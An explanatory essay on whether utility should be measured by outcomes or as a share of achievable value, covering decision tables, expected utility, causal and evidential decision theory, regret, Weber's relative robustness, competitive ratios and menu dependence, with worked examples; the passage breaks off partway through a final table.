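# Whether utility should be defined relative to achievable value or to outcomes

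## Utility, options and outcomes

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what the agent wants and believes. Its main quantity is utility, a number that measures how desirable something is to the agent. The usual definition, outcome-based utility, assigns this number to the outcome, which is whatever results from a choice, described in as much detail as the agent cares about. A given outcome therefore has the same utility whether it was the best or the worst available. A rival definition divides the value the agent obtained by the achievable value, which is the most that any available option would have yielded. The resulting share of achievable value can rank two people in the opposite order from outcome-based utility.

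Suppose Ada harvests 60 tonnes of apples from an orchard that would have yielded 100 if she had pruned it in February, while Ben harvests 10 tonnes from a small plot, which is the most he could have grown there. Ada did better if we compare the size of their harvests, but Ben did better if we compare how much of the achievable harvest each of them got, since he got all of it and she got three fifths. These judgments are compatible because they answer different questions. The disagreement starts when someone wants to use a single number, called utility, both to decide what Ada should do next February and to measure how well she did this year.

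### The decision table

The standard way to set out a choice is a table with a row for each option and a column for each state of the world. An option (many authors write "act") is something the agent can choose, and the options available in a decision make up its menu. A state is a way the world might be that affects the result and is outside the agent's control. Each cell holds the outcome of one option in one state.

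The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The walker thinks rain 60% likely and attaches these utilities to the outcomes:

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

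The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities in its row, each weighted by its probability. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. According to expected utility theory, the agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility, so the walker should take the umbrella.

If the three utilities are instead 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the order of the outcomes is the same as before, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the advice is now to leave it. A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough to make the decision. The utilities must also reflect how far apart the outcomes are, and it is fair to ask where anyone gets that information.

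### Zero and unit

Frank Ramsey in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 derived utility from preferences between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with holidays. You like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. In a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, the chance of Cardiff is raised until you are indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, then on a scale where Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 0.75.

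The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states when this works for a person's preferences as a whole. It requires four things:

- The person can compare any two lotteries (completeness).
- The preferences do not run in a circle (transitivity).
- If B falls between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity).
- Mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries, at the same probability, does not reverse the preference between them (independence).

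Preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. If u represents these preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b. Here a sets the unit and b sets the zero point, and nothing in the person's preferences favours one choice of unit or zero point over another.

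This freedom to choose a scale doesn't affect outcome-based utility as a guide to choice, because all the permitted functions rank a person's options the same way. But it does change the ratios between utilities. Suppose someone ends up in Bangkok when they could have had Cardiff. On the first scale, with Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 0.75 and Cardiff at 1, they got 75% of the best available utility. On a second scale, with Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5, they got 80%. Adding 99 to every number on the first scale makes it 99.75%. (The first two scales are the encyclopedia's; the percentages are an added illustration.) All three scales represent the same preferences, so the percentage depends on an arbitrary choice of scale and isn't a fact about the person.

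Ratios of utility differences, however, are the same on every permitted scale. For example, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is always three quarters of the step from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The philosopher Broome makes the general point in *Lessons from economics* that the ratios of differences in a utility function of this kind are significant, but the zero and the unit are not. Speaking of a share of utility therefore requires an added convention for which outcome counts as zero.

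Weight has a natural zero, because an empty barn holds zero tonnes of apples. Changing the unit of weight preserves ratios, just as converting inches to centimetres does by multiplying every length by 2.54, but adding 7 to every measurement would change them. Preferences over lotteries don't fix a zero for utility, so Ada's three fifths seems like a plain fact when measured in tonnes, but in utility it depends on where we choose to put zero.

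Comparisons between people raise a related difficulty. Two travellers may agree on everything about the three cities, including the lottery, while one loves Cardiff and the other thinks it only the least bad of the three. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, their utility functions give no basis for comparing how well off they are. Saying that Ada has more utility than Ben therefore also requires an added convention, which must set a common zero and a common unit. A share requires a weaker convention that sets a zero for each person, because the unit cancels in the division. Under either definition, preferences alone cannot settle who did better.

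### Three jobs for one word

In ordinary English, utility means usefulness. Broome's *Utility* (1991) notes that Jeremy Bentham narrowed the word to mean a thing's tendency to produce benefit or pleasure or to prevent harm. Economists later used it for the value of a function that represents a person's preferences, and many also kept using it for the person's good. The word now has three meanings, and much of the dispute over how to define utility depends on which one a writer has in mind.

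One use of utility is to represent preferences. In this use, "A has more utility than B" means that the person prefers A to B, and it doesn't imply that A is better for them. Broome insists on this distinction. If utility in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense measured a person's good directly, an hour of some worthwhile activity for certain would be exactly as good as an even gamble between two hours and none. That is hard to believe, because the certain hour may well be better. Broome quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who pointed out in 1951 that one could square every utility on the scale and describe the same behaviour as maximising the expected square root of the new values.

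The choice affects any share. Suppose Ada has secured 60% of the achievable apples, and her utility is the square root of her tonnage, with zero set at no apples. She has then secured about 77% of the achievable utility. The figures are invented, but they show that even after we set the zero, the share depends on whether we measure apples or utility.

Utility is also used to guide choices. An agent that does not yet know the state of the world weights the utility of each outcome by its probability and picks the row of the table with the highest expected utility. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility works well for this because, as already noted, its arbitrary zero and unit never affect which option is best.

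Grading a performance afterwards is a different task. Suppose the walker has the original utilities and it stays dry. A walker who sensibly took the umbrella gets 5 of the 10 available in that weather, a grade of one half. A careless walker who left the umbrella behind gets 10 out of 10 for a worse decision. These grades are again an added calculation, and they treat getting wet as zero. The grader knows what the weather did, but the walker had to choose without knowing, so this kind of grade measures luck as well as judgement. The bare utility function is also least suited to this task. Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry in an online reference work, warns that there is no invariant way to say how much utility an agent scored over its life, since one could just as well double every number.

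José Luis Bermúdez makes a similar division, arguing that no single version of decision theory can guide action, assess agents, and explain and predict behaviour. By assessment he means asking whether the agent framed the problem properly and reasoned to the option that was best by the agent's own beliefs and desires, which is different from the grade just described. The walker with the umbrella passes his test in any weather. In *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of his book, Buchak (2009) points out that the person who assesses often has information that the person who deliberates does not, and this applies to both kinds of assessment. Buchak finds it more plausible that a theory can serve for assessment without being usable in deliberation than that it must serve for both or neither. If that is right, a share of achievable value could be a reasonable grade and still be a bad guide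 to action, and an argument against using it for one purpose would not count against using it for the other.

### Causation, prediction and determinism

The walker's table works because the weather does not depend on the umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a case without this independence. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he should not study. His mistake is to treat passing and failing as states even though studying helps him pass.

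In 1981, David Lewis repaired this by using dependency hypotheses as the table's columns. A dependency hypothesis, K, is a full statement of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on the options. Three matter for the student: he would pass only if he studied, he would pass either way, or he would fail either way. Studying is a waste under the last two, but the student's table had no column for the first.

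Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that ranks options by what they would bring about, holding fixed what they cannot affect. In Lewis's version the expected utility of an option A is

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A,K),

where P(K) is the agent's probability for a dependency hypothesis, V(A,K) is the value of taking A if that hypothesis is true, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that ranks options by how good the news of choosing them would be. Its formula is

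V(A) = Σ P(K given A) × V(A,K).

CDT and EDT differ only in their weights. CDT uses the agent's current probability for K, and EDT uses the probability K would have if the agent learned that he was going to choose A. When the choice is no evidence about K, the weights are the same, so the verdicts are too.

They can differ in ordinary settings. In an invented version of the student's case, passing is worth 10 and the effort of studying subtracts 1. He gives probability 0.5 to passing only if he studies, 0.3 to passing either way and 0.2 to failing either way. By the causal formula, studying is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7, and not studying is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3.

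Suppose that, in his experience, the people who skip studying are mostly those who don't need to study. If he does not study, he would then be 90% confident that he passes either way and 10% confident that he needed to study. If he does study, his probabilities for the three hypotheses would be 0.6, 0.15 and 0.25. These probabilities match the figures above if he thinks he is 80% likely to study. The evidential formula now gives 6.5 for studying and 9 for not studying. Unless he has better evidence about his ability, not studying would be strong evidence that he is able, but it would not make him any more able.

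In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow notes that the evidential sum is the same however one divides up the possibilities, whereas the causal sum depends on having the right columns. EDT therefore has no special need of dependency hypotheses. Gallow adds that in simple cases one can write a dependency hypothesis as a list of conditionals, one for each option, of the form "if I took this option, that outcome would result." Where chance is involved, the list gives the chances of outcomes instead. Anyone who wants to say how much was achievable also needs such a list.

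The most famous case in which the two rules lead to different choices is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. The agent knows that a reliable predictor (one common version makes her right 90% of the time) has already forecast the choice, and that she put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both.

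| | The million is in the opaque box | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The columns here are dependency hypotheses, since nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box, and so CDT favours taking both boxes. EDT favours taking one because the choice is strong evidence about which column is true. Authors often treat the dollar amounts as utilities. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, for example, explicitly assumes that the agent values dollars linearly. Neither rule's recommendation depends on where the zero of utility is set, but a share of achievable value does, and calculating that share directly from the dollars implicitly sets the zero at going home with nothing.

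A predictor this good raises the question of whether the choice was also settled in advance. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow exactly one future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes it from fatalism, the view that certain things will happen whatever anyone does, and from predictability, since a world could be deterministic even if nobody in it could use its laws to make forecasts. If determinism is true, the state of the world a century ago and the laws of nature already settled that Ada would leave her trees unpruned this February. Anyone who says that 100 tonnes were achievable then needs to explain in what sense she could have pruned them.

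## Utility as a share of achievable value

Suppose for now that we have settled which options are available, and that the agent is uncertain only about the state of the world. There are several ways to compare what the agent got with what it could have got, and they can lead to different choices.

### Ratio, difference and range

Write v(A,s) for the value that option A yields in state s. Let best(s) be the highest value that any option on the menu yields in that state, which is the achievable value, and let worst(s) be the lowest. An option can then have three scores in each state:

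- The share of achievable value is the ratio v(A,s) / best(s).
- Regret is the difference best(s) − v(A,s), so a low score is good.
- The range measure is [v(A,s) − worst(s)] / [best(s) − worst(s)]. It gives the worst option 0, the best option 1, and anything else its position in between.

In an invented example, an investor must choose between two businesses, Venture and Steady. She thinks the coming year is equally likely to bring a boom or a slump.

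| | Boom (0.5) | Slump (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture | 100 | 2 | 51 |
| Steady | 60 | 10 | 35 |
| Achievable value | 100 | 10 | 55 |

Scoring each option in each state and averaging over the two states gives these results:

| | Share (boom, slump) | Expected share | Regret (boom, slump) | Expected regret | Range (boom, slump) | Expected range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
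| Venture | 1, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0, 8 | 4 | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| Steady | 0.6, 1 | 0.8 | 40, 0 | 20 | 0, 1 | 0.5 |

Venture has higher expected utility and lower expected regret, but Steady has a higher expected share. They tie on the range measure because, with only two options, it gives 1 to the better one and 0 to the other. Each option's average is therefore its probability of being the better one, and that probability is the same for both.

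The measures can also disagree when the odds aren't even. Expected utility and regret favour Venture if the chance of a boom is above 1/6, the range measure only if it is above 1/2, and expected share only if it is above 2/3. An investor who thinks a boom 60% likely would therefore choose Steady if she used expected share, but Venture if she used any of the other three.

### Why regret agrees with expected utility and the share does not

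The agreement between regret and expected utility is general. The expected regret of an option A is

Σ P(s) × [best(s) − v(A,s)] = Σ P(s) × best(s) − Σ P(s) × v(A,s).

The first sum on the right is the average achievable value, which is 55 in the example. It doesn't contain A, so it is the same for every option. The second sum is A's expected utility. Expected regret is therefore a constant minus expected utility (55 − 51 = 4 for Venture and 55 − 35 = 20 for Steady). Ranking options from lowest to highest expected regret gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest expected utility.

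This proof requires the probabilities of the states to be the same whichever option the agent chooses. Suppose instead that choosing Steady made a slump certain. Steady would then have an expected regret of 0, because it is the best option in a slump, but an expected utility of only 10. Venture would still have an expected regret of 4 and an expected utility of 51. An investor who minimised regret would therefore choose Steady, even though this would limit the achievable value to 10. CDT does not let the probabilities vary with the option in this way when the columns are dependency hypotheses, because it uses the agent's current probabilities for every option.

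The expected share of A can be rearranged in a similar way:

Σ P(s) × [v(A,s) / best(s)] = Σ [P(s) / best(s)] × v(A,s).

This is the formula for expected utility, except that the weight on each state is its probability divided by the best value available in it. Every best value must be positive for this to make sense. In the example, the boom has a weight of 0.5/100 = 0.005 and the slump has a weight of 0.5/10 = 0.05, so the slump counts ten times as much. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 1/11 and 10/11. An investor who maximises her expected share therefore chooses like an expected-utility maximiser who is 91% sure that a slump is coming.

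The range measure also reweights the states, but it divides by the gap between the best and worst options in each state. That gap is 40 in the boom and 8 in the slump, so a one-unit difference in value counts five times as much in the slump.

This extra weight is hard to justify if the numbers in the table are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. By definition, the investor then prefers an even gamble between outcomes worth 100 and 2 to one between outcomes worth 60 and 10, so telling her to choose Steady means telling her to choose the option she likes less. Someone who defends the share as a guide to choice could reply that the numbers measure something else, such as money, or that the outcomes leave out something she cares about, such as the pain of a missed opportunity. Either reply requires changing the table, and once the table is correct, the division seems unnecessary.

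The preference for Steady is not caution, because the share gives extra weight to states where little is achievable rather than to poor outcomes. Suppose there are two equally likely states. One option yields 10 in both, another yields 0 in the first and 20 in the second, and a third yields 100 in the first and 2 in the second. The first two options have the same expected utility, and a cautious agent would prefer the sure 10. But the gamble between 0 and 20 has the higher expected share, at 0.5, while the sure 10 has an expected share of 0.3 (a tenth of the achievable 100 in the first state and half of the achievable 20 in the second).

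### Where the scale starts

Moving the zero of the scale changes a share, as the holiday example showed, and it can also reverse a recommendation. If we add 100 to every payoff, the investor's table becomes:

| | Boom | Slump | Expected utility | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture | 200 | 102 | 151 | 0.96 |
| Steady | 160 | 110 | 135 | 0.90 |

Regret, the range measure and the gap in expected utility are unchanged, but the expected share now favours Venture. The two tables represent the same preferences. If the payoffs are sums of money that the investor values linearly, the second table could be the first with her savings of 100 added. Whether the expected share favours Venture would then depend on whether she counts only what she earns this year or everything she owns at the end of it.

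The verdict changes once the added amount passes 12.5. As the amount grows further, all the shares approach 1, and their ranking comes to match the one that expected utility gives. This is because each share falls short of 1 by the regret divided by the best value. After adding 10,000, the best values are 10,100 and 10,010, so dividing by one rather than the other makes little difference.

The ratio fails more seriously when the best achievable value is negative or zero. If we subtract 20 from every original payoff, the investor loses 18 in a slump under Venture and 10 under Steady. The best value in a slump is then −10, so Venture's share is −18/−10 = 1.8, or 180%, even though she loses nearly twice as much as she had to. If we subtract 10 instead, the best value is 0 and the ratio is undefined.

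Anyone who uses a share of utility therefore needs a reason for where they put the zero. A natural candidate is what the agent would get by default. Weber (2022), in *Relatively robust decisions*, bases a decision rule on the share and requires a default decision that yields at least zero in every state. He suggests that the agent can set the default's worst result to zero, so that the scale measures gains over an outside option. He then considers only decisions that never fall below zero, and counts the share as 1 in any state where the best value is zero.

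This convention makes sense for an investor who could leave her money in the bank. It is less helpful when the default is unclear. If she already runs Steady and treats it as her default, its worst result of 10 becomes zero, Venture's payoff in a slump becomes −8, and Weber's rule excludes Venture before comparing any ratios.

Subtracting the lowest payoff in the table from every payoff always removes negative numbers. Weber gives reasons against doing this routinely, including that zero is the reference point for the whole evaluation. In *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions*, however, Weber (2025) says that requiring nonnegative values involves no loss of generality, because one can shift any criterion upwards. But as the investor's example shows, a shift can change which option has the larger share.

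The range measure avoids the problem because subtracting the worst value removes any constant added to every payoff. In *Differential approximation*, a survey of ways to grade approximation algorithms, Ausiello and Paschos (2005) report a proof that no ratio calculated only from the value obtained and the best value can be stable when we shift and rescale the values. They recommend the range measure, which they call the differential ratio.

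The main example concerns two problems about a network of points joined by lines. One is to find the smallest set of points that touches every line, and the other is to find the largest set in which no two points are joined. These are the same problem, since the points left out of a solution to the first are a solution to the second. In an invented case, a network has 100 points, the smallest set touching every line has 50, and an algorithm finds one with 75. That set is 1.5 times as large as it needs to be. The 25 points left over are a solution to the second problem, but only half of the 50 possible. On the range measure, the algorithm scores 0.5 on both problems.

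Ausiello and Paschos also point out that an ordinary ratio can make an algorithm look better than it is. In most networks, the smallest set of points that touches every line contains at least half the points, so taking every point gives a set at most twice as large as the smallest one. A well-known algorithm for the problem guarantees nothing better than this factor of two.

The range measure also has drawbacks. Steady yields 60 in a boom but scores 0 because no other option was worse. The score depends on the worst option available, which the agent may never have seriously considered. If all the options are equally good, the measure divides zero by zero, so Ausiello and Paschos set it to 1 by convention.

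### Averaging ratios and dividing averages

We calculate the expected share by dividing in each state and then averaging the ratios. We could instead average first and divide once. Venture's expected utility of 51 is the highest on the menu, and Steady's is 35, so Venture gets 51/51 = 1 and Steady gets 35/51, or about 0.69.

Within a single problem, this ratio of averages ranks options the same way expected utility does, because every option has the same denominator. It is useful only for comparing performances in different problems. Suppose a second investor chooses an option with an expected utility of 18 from a menu where the best is 20. Her score is 0.9, compared with 0.69 for someone who chose Steady from the first menu, even though her expected utility is only about half as large. This is the comparison between Ada and Ben again. The ratio still requires a fixed zero point, because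 adding 100 to the payoffs in the original table raises Steady's score from 0.69 to 0.89.

The two kinds of ratio can differ enormously. Ezra, Leonardi and colleagues (2022) study the difference in *Prophet Inequalities via the Expected Competitive Ratio*. A prophet inequality compares someone who sees valuable items one at a time, and must accept or reject each on the spot, with a prophet who knows all the values in advance. A classic result from the 1970s and 1980s is that someone who may keep only one item, and who knows the distribution each value comes from, always has a strategy whose expected value is at least half the prophet's.

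In one of Ezra and colleagues' examples, with numbers filled in for illustration, the first box is certain to contain 1. The second contains 102 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing, so its expected value is 1.02. Waiting for the second box gives the higher ratio of averages, but the average ratio is about 0.99 for the first box and 0.01 for the second. Many people would take the first box, and Ezra and colleagues see the average ratio as a way to capture this kind of risk aversion.

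In another of their examples, the first box again contains 1, but the second contains 10,000 with probability 1% and 0.0001 otherwise, for an expected value of about 100. The average ratio still favours the first box, again by about 0.99 to 0.01, because that box is the better choice 99 times out of 100, and missing the 10,000 in the remaining case can lower the ratio by no more than 1. If these numbers are utilities, an agent who maximises the average ratio gives up 99% of the expected utility available. Ezra and colleagues acknowledge that in some cases maximising the average ratio gives poor guarantees even to people who dislike risk.

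They also prove a bound relating the best attainable scores on the two measures, allowing a different strategy for each. If any part of a permitted selection is also permitted and the values are independent, the best ratio of averages is always at least 1/68 of the best average ratio. There is no such guarantee in the other direction, because in some problems the best average ratio is arbitrarily close to zero while the best ratio of averages stays above a fixed level.

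The case for the average ratio is most convincing when someone has to answer for each occasion separately. A marketplace that allocates limited resources every day may want to assure its customers that it achieves a good fraction of what is possible on a typical day, and a high average across the year doesn't give them that assurance. This is a reason for the marketplace to care about daily shares, but it doesn't show that utility should be defined as a day's share.

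### What the benchmark knows

The prophet knows the state before choosing, and the investor doesn't. A prophet with the investor's menu would take Venture in a boom and Steady in a slump, and expect to get 55. The investor can expect at most 51, by choosing Venture. The difference of 4 is Venture's expected regret, and it is also the most it would be worth paying to learn the state in advance. Even a perfectly sensible investor has some expected regret compared with a prophet.

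Dividing by the prophet's 55 gives Venture 0.93 and Steady 0.64. Dividing by 51 gives Venture a full score, because no one with the investor's information could have expected more. The benchmark matters a lot for grading. The walker who sensibly took an umbrella on a dry day got only one half, but she gets full marks when compared with the best expected utility open to someone who thought rain 60% likely.

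A benchmark can also allow for limits on what the agent can do with its information. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a language model uses its abilities in pursuit of a goal, by applying a range measure to average performance. A score of 0 matches a baseline that makes no use of the model's abilities, and a score of 1 matches the performance expected if the model used them fully. A model can therefore score 1 on a task that it doesn't solve perfectly. The score depends on the researchers' estimate of what the model could achieve, so a score above 1 would mean that they had misjudged its abilities.

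EPFL's *A New Measure for Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a more recent measure of Weber's, which returns to full information as the benchmark. For each decision in a past record, it divides the regret by the best payoff, then averages the resulting fractions. Weber uses this average to measure how much missing information hurt the decision-maker. If there was only one option, the measure is zero whatever happened, because the decision-maker necessarily got the best result available.

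### Relative robustness

Weber's earlier decision rule, relative robustness, is for an agent who has no probabilities for the states. A traditional rule for this situation is to choose the option with the best worst-case payoff. Weber objects that this rule makes the agent prepare for bad states and ignore what it could gain in good ones. He thinks that people naturally judge a result as a percentage of what was possible, and he proposes choosing the option with the highest minimum share of the achievable value across states. He calls this minimum share the performance index. Weber still defines utility by outcomes, and divides it by the achievable value afterwards.

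He illustrates the rule with three actions and three states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Lowest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 88 | 1/12 |
| Action 2 | 7 | 6 | 32 | 6 | 64 | 1/3 |
| Action 3 | 1 | 2 | 96 | 1 | 11 | 1/12 |

Action 1 has the best worst-case payoff. Leonard Savage's 1951 criterion chooses action 3, which has the smallest maximum regret. Minimizing average regret would be equivalent to maximizing expected utility, but Savage's criterion is a distinct rule because it uses the maximum over states. Weber's rule chooses action 2, which isn't the best action in any state but always yields at least a third of what was possible.

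If the three states are equally probable, action 1 has the highest average share at 0.69, compared with 0.51 for action 2 and 0.43 for action 3. We calculated these averages for this report. Maximising the expected share can therefore favour a different action from guaranteeing a minimum share, so Weber's reasons for guaranteeing a minimum are not reasons for maximising the expected share.

His main result makes the performance index easier to find. Suppose the states run from low to high, and a higher state makes a larger action more attractive compared with a smaller one, both in absolute terms and in proportion. Under some further technical conditions, the lowest share of any reasonable action occurs in the lowest or the highest state, so the agent can ignore the states in between. If a larger action also does worse in the lowest state and better in the highest, and actions vary continuously,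 the best action is the one whose shares in the two extreme states are equal.

In a simple case, the payoff is 1 − (x − s)², where x is the action and the state s lies between 1 and 2. Someone who knew the state would set x equal to it and get 1. Choosing x = 1.5 guarantees at least 0.75.

Weber then applies the rule to a consumer who must decide how much of a service to buy without knowing how much she will value it, and compares it with other rules across 4,000 randomly drawn states:

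| What the consumer optimises | Amount bought | Lowest share | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest share | 42.6 | 71% | 2,276 |
| Worst payoff | 27.6 | 51% | 1,892 |
| Expected payoff, all states equally likely | 48.0 | 48% | 2,305 |
| Largest regret | 53.9 | 13% | 2,269 |

Compared with maximising the expected payoff, Weber's rule lowers the average by about 1% and raises the lowest share from 48% to 71%. That seems worthwhile for someone who doesn't trust her probabilities. But the very poor result for minimising the largest regret depends on the assumption that the consumer dislikes having too much of the service. In a variant where the excess only wastes money, Weber finds that minimising regret guarantees 83%, close to the 88% that his own rule guarantees.

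### Competitive ratios

Weber traces the idea of relative performance to computer science, where Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan used it in 1985 to analyse online algorithms. An online algorithm must process each piece of its input as it arrives, without access to later pieces. Its competitive ratio compares its result with that of an optimal offline algorithm, which has the whole input from the start.

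A standard illustration is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, and who doesn't know how long the season will last. Suppose she rents for nine days and buys on the tenth. If the season ends within nine days, she has spent as little as possible. If it lasts longer, she spends 19, whereas buying on the first day would have cost 10. She therefore never pays more than 1.9 times the minimum.

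*Online Competitive Searching for Rays in the Half-plane* (2025) gives the general definition that an algorithm is C-competitive if its cost on every input is at most C times the optimal cost plus a constant. The constant allows for small inputs on which the first few steps unavoidably have a high cost compared with the optimum. The paper also mentions a swimmer lost in fog who is looking for a straight shoreline. If she swims in a suitable spiral, she is guaranteed to travel at most about 13.8 times the shortest distance to the shore.

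When the aim is to maximize gains rather than minimize costs, the ratio is a share in the ordinary sense. *Modern Primal-Dual Frameworks for Prior-Free Online Resource Allocation* (2026) defines it as the fraction of the offline optimum that an algorithm secures on every input, even one chosen by an adversary. The ratio remains a standard way to evaluate algorithms. *When to Match* (2026), for example, uses it for platforms deciding whether to match customers now or wait for better matches, and proves that one policy's cost is at most twice the offline optimum on the class of inputs it considers.

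Competitive ratios avoid most of the problem of choosing a zero because distances, waiting times and sums of money already have one. Like Weber's index, they are worst-case guarantees. Their success therefore supports using shares to grade a method when nobody has probabilities for the inputs. It gives little support to averaging shares across states when the agent does have probabilities, or to dividing utilities whose zero is arbitrary.

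### Range normalisation

The range measure is also used to put different people's utilities on a common scale. One proposal, the zero-one rule, assigns 0 to each person's worst alternative and 1 to their best. Ted Lockhart proposed a similar rule for someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. It gives each theory the same range of moral rightness in any given decision.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues against both. Its main example is Sophie, who has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% confidence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. She could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. If both theories have the same range over all possible options, telling a lie is as bad on the second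 theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the first. Her 1% confidence in the second theory is then enough to make her tell the truth. The paper proposes equalising the variance of the theories instead, because variance depends on all the options, not only the two extremes.

Lockhart's version sets the range afresh in each decision. The paper also objects that this prevents any decision from having higher stakes for a theory than any other. Whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a follower of Kant, and equal ranges would hide the difference.

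The same complaint applies to the range measure when we use it on the investor's table, with states in place of theories. A boom puts 40 units at stake and a slump only 8, but the measure treats them as equal. Similarly, multiplying both payoffs in the slump by ten would raise the stakes there to 80 units but leave every share unchanged. The case for equalising is also weaker here than it is for moral theories. There may be no fact about how one theory's units compare with another's, so comparing them requires some convention. But the investor's utilities for the two states are already on one scale, and dividing each state's payoffs by its own best value loses the information about how their stakes compare.

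The online post *Best utility normalisation method to date?* rescales each utility function by the gap between its best policy and a default policy. One commenter asks what happens if we are unsure how large the universe is. If we calculate the gap once, as an average over all possible sizes, then learning that the universe is large could lead us to put almost all our effort into total utilitarianism, which values a world by the sum of its wellbeing. The reply discusses calculating a separate gap for each possible size instead. Total utilitarianism would then have less weight in large universes and more in small ones, even though, by its own standard, most of the value at stake is in the large ones.

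## How the measure changes with the menu

Suppose the investor hears of a third business, Salvage, which buys up the stock of failed firms. It yields 0 in a boom and 100 in a slump. Venture and Steady yield the same as before, and a boom is still as likely as a slump.

| | Boom (0.5) | Slump (0.5) | Expected utility | Expected share | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture | 100 | 2 | 51 | 0.51 | 98 |
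| Steady | 60 | 10 | 35 | 0.35 | 90 |
| Salvage | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 100 |

On the original menu, Steady had the higher expected share, at 0.8 against Venture's 0.6. Adding Salvage raises the achievable value in a slump from 10 to 100, so Steady's 10 falls from a full share to a tenth. Venture now leads by 0.51 to 0.35, although neither business has changed. This is an example of menu dependence, in which adding or removing a third option changes the ranking of the other two.

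Under minimax regret, Savage's rule of choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, the choice switches in the opposite direction, from Venture to Steady. On the original menu, the maximum regret was 8 for Venture and 40 for Steady. Adding Salvage raises these to 98 and 90.

Changing the menu doesn't reverse the ranking by expected regret, because expected regret still ranks options the way expected utility does. The menu affects the ranking if we divide by the achievable value or look only at the state where regret is largest. The range measure also divides, and under it the change of menu turns a tie between Venture and Steady into a lead for Venture, 0.5 to 0.34.

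### Irrelevant alternatives

Expected share and minimax regret both violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. For preferences, this condition requires that someone who prefers A to B still prefers A to B when C becomes available. Robert (2025), in *The Principles of Rational Choice*, also gives a version for choice, which requires that an option worth choosing from a large menu remain worth choosing when other options are removed. An investor who maximises her expected share violates the choice version, since she picks Venture from the three businesses but Steady when Salvage is removed.

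One argument for the condition is that theorems deriving utilities from preferences rely on it, at least implicitly, as Robert acknowledges. Another is that anyone who violates it is easy to steer. A broker who earns commission on Venture can sell it to the share-maximising investor just by mentioning Salvage, which she won't buy. A broker who earns commission on Steady can use the same trick on an investor who follows minimax regret.

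The condition applies when the table is the same apart from the extra row. It still allows the investor to learn from the menu. If the existence of Salvage were a sign that a slump was coming, she would have a good reason to reconsider, but the probabilities in her table would change too. Describing the outcomes so that they include the options she gave up would also change the table.

### Expected comparative utility

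Robert thinks that rational choice violates the condition. He accepts that rational preferences maximise expected utility, but he argues that a person should choose the most choiceworthy option, and that this isn't always the one she rationally prefers. His measure of choiceworthiness is expected comparative utility:

ECU(A) = Σ P(s) × [u(A,s) − u(best alternative to A, s)].

The best alternative to A is whichever *other* option has the highest utility in that state. Regret compares A with the best option on the menu, which may be A itself, so the best option always has a regret of zero. In Robert's measure, the best option instead scores its lead over the runner-up. We can therefore rewrite the formula as

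ECU(A) = expected utility of A − average achievable value + A's average lead,

where the lead is zero in any state in which A isn't the best. The average achievable value is the same for every option, so any disagreement with expected utility comes from the lead. (Robert's final measure also subtracts the highest ECU among an option's alternatives, but this leaves the order unchanged.)

In finite problems, the theory always agrees with expected utility when there are only two options, but it may not when there are three. By a calculation added for this report, the investor's ECUs are −29 for Venture, −65 for Steady and −5 for Salvage, so under the theory she should choose Salvage. Its expected utility is 1 lower than Venture's, but it beats the next-best option by 90 in the slump, while Venture beats the next-best option by only 40 in the boom.

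Robert also gives an example in which the added option is one that nobody should take:

| | State 1 (0.001) | State 2 (0.999) | Expected utility | ECU without C | ECU with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 | 1.999 | 0.001 | −0.899 |
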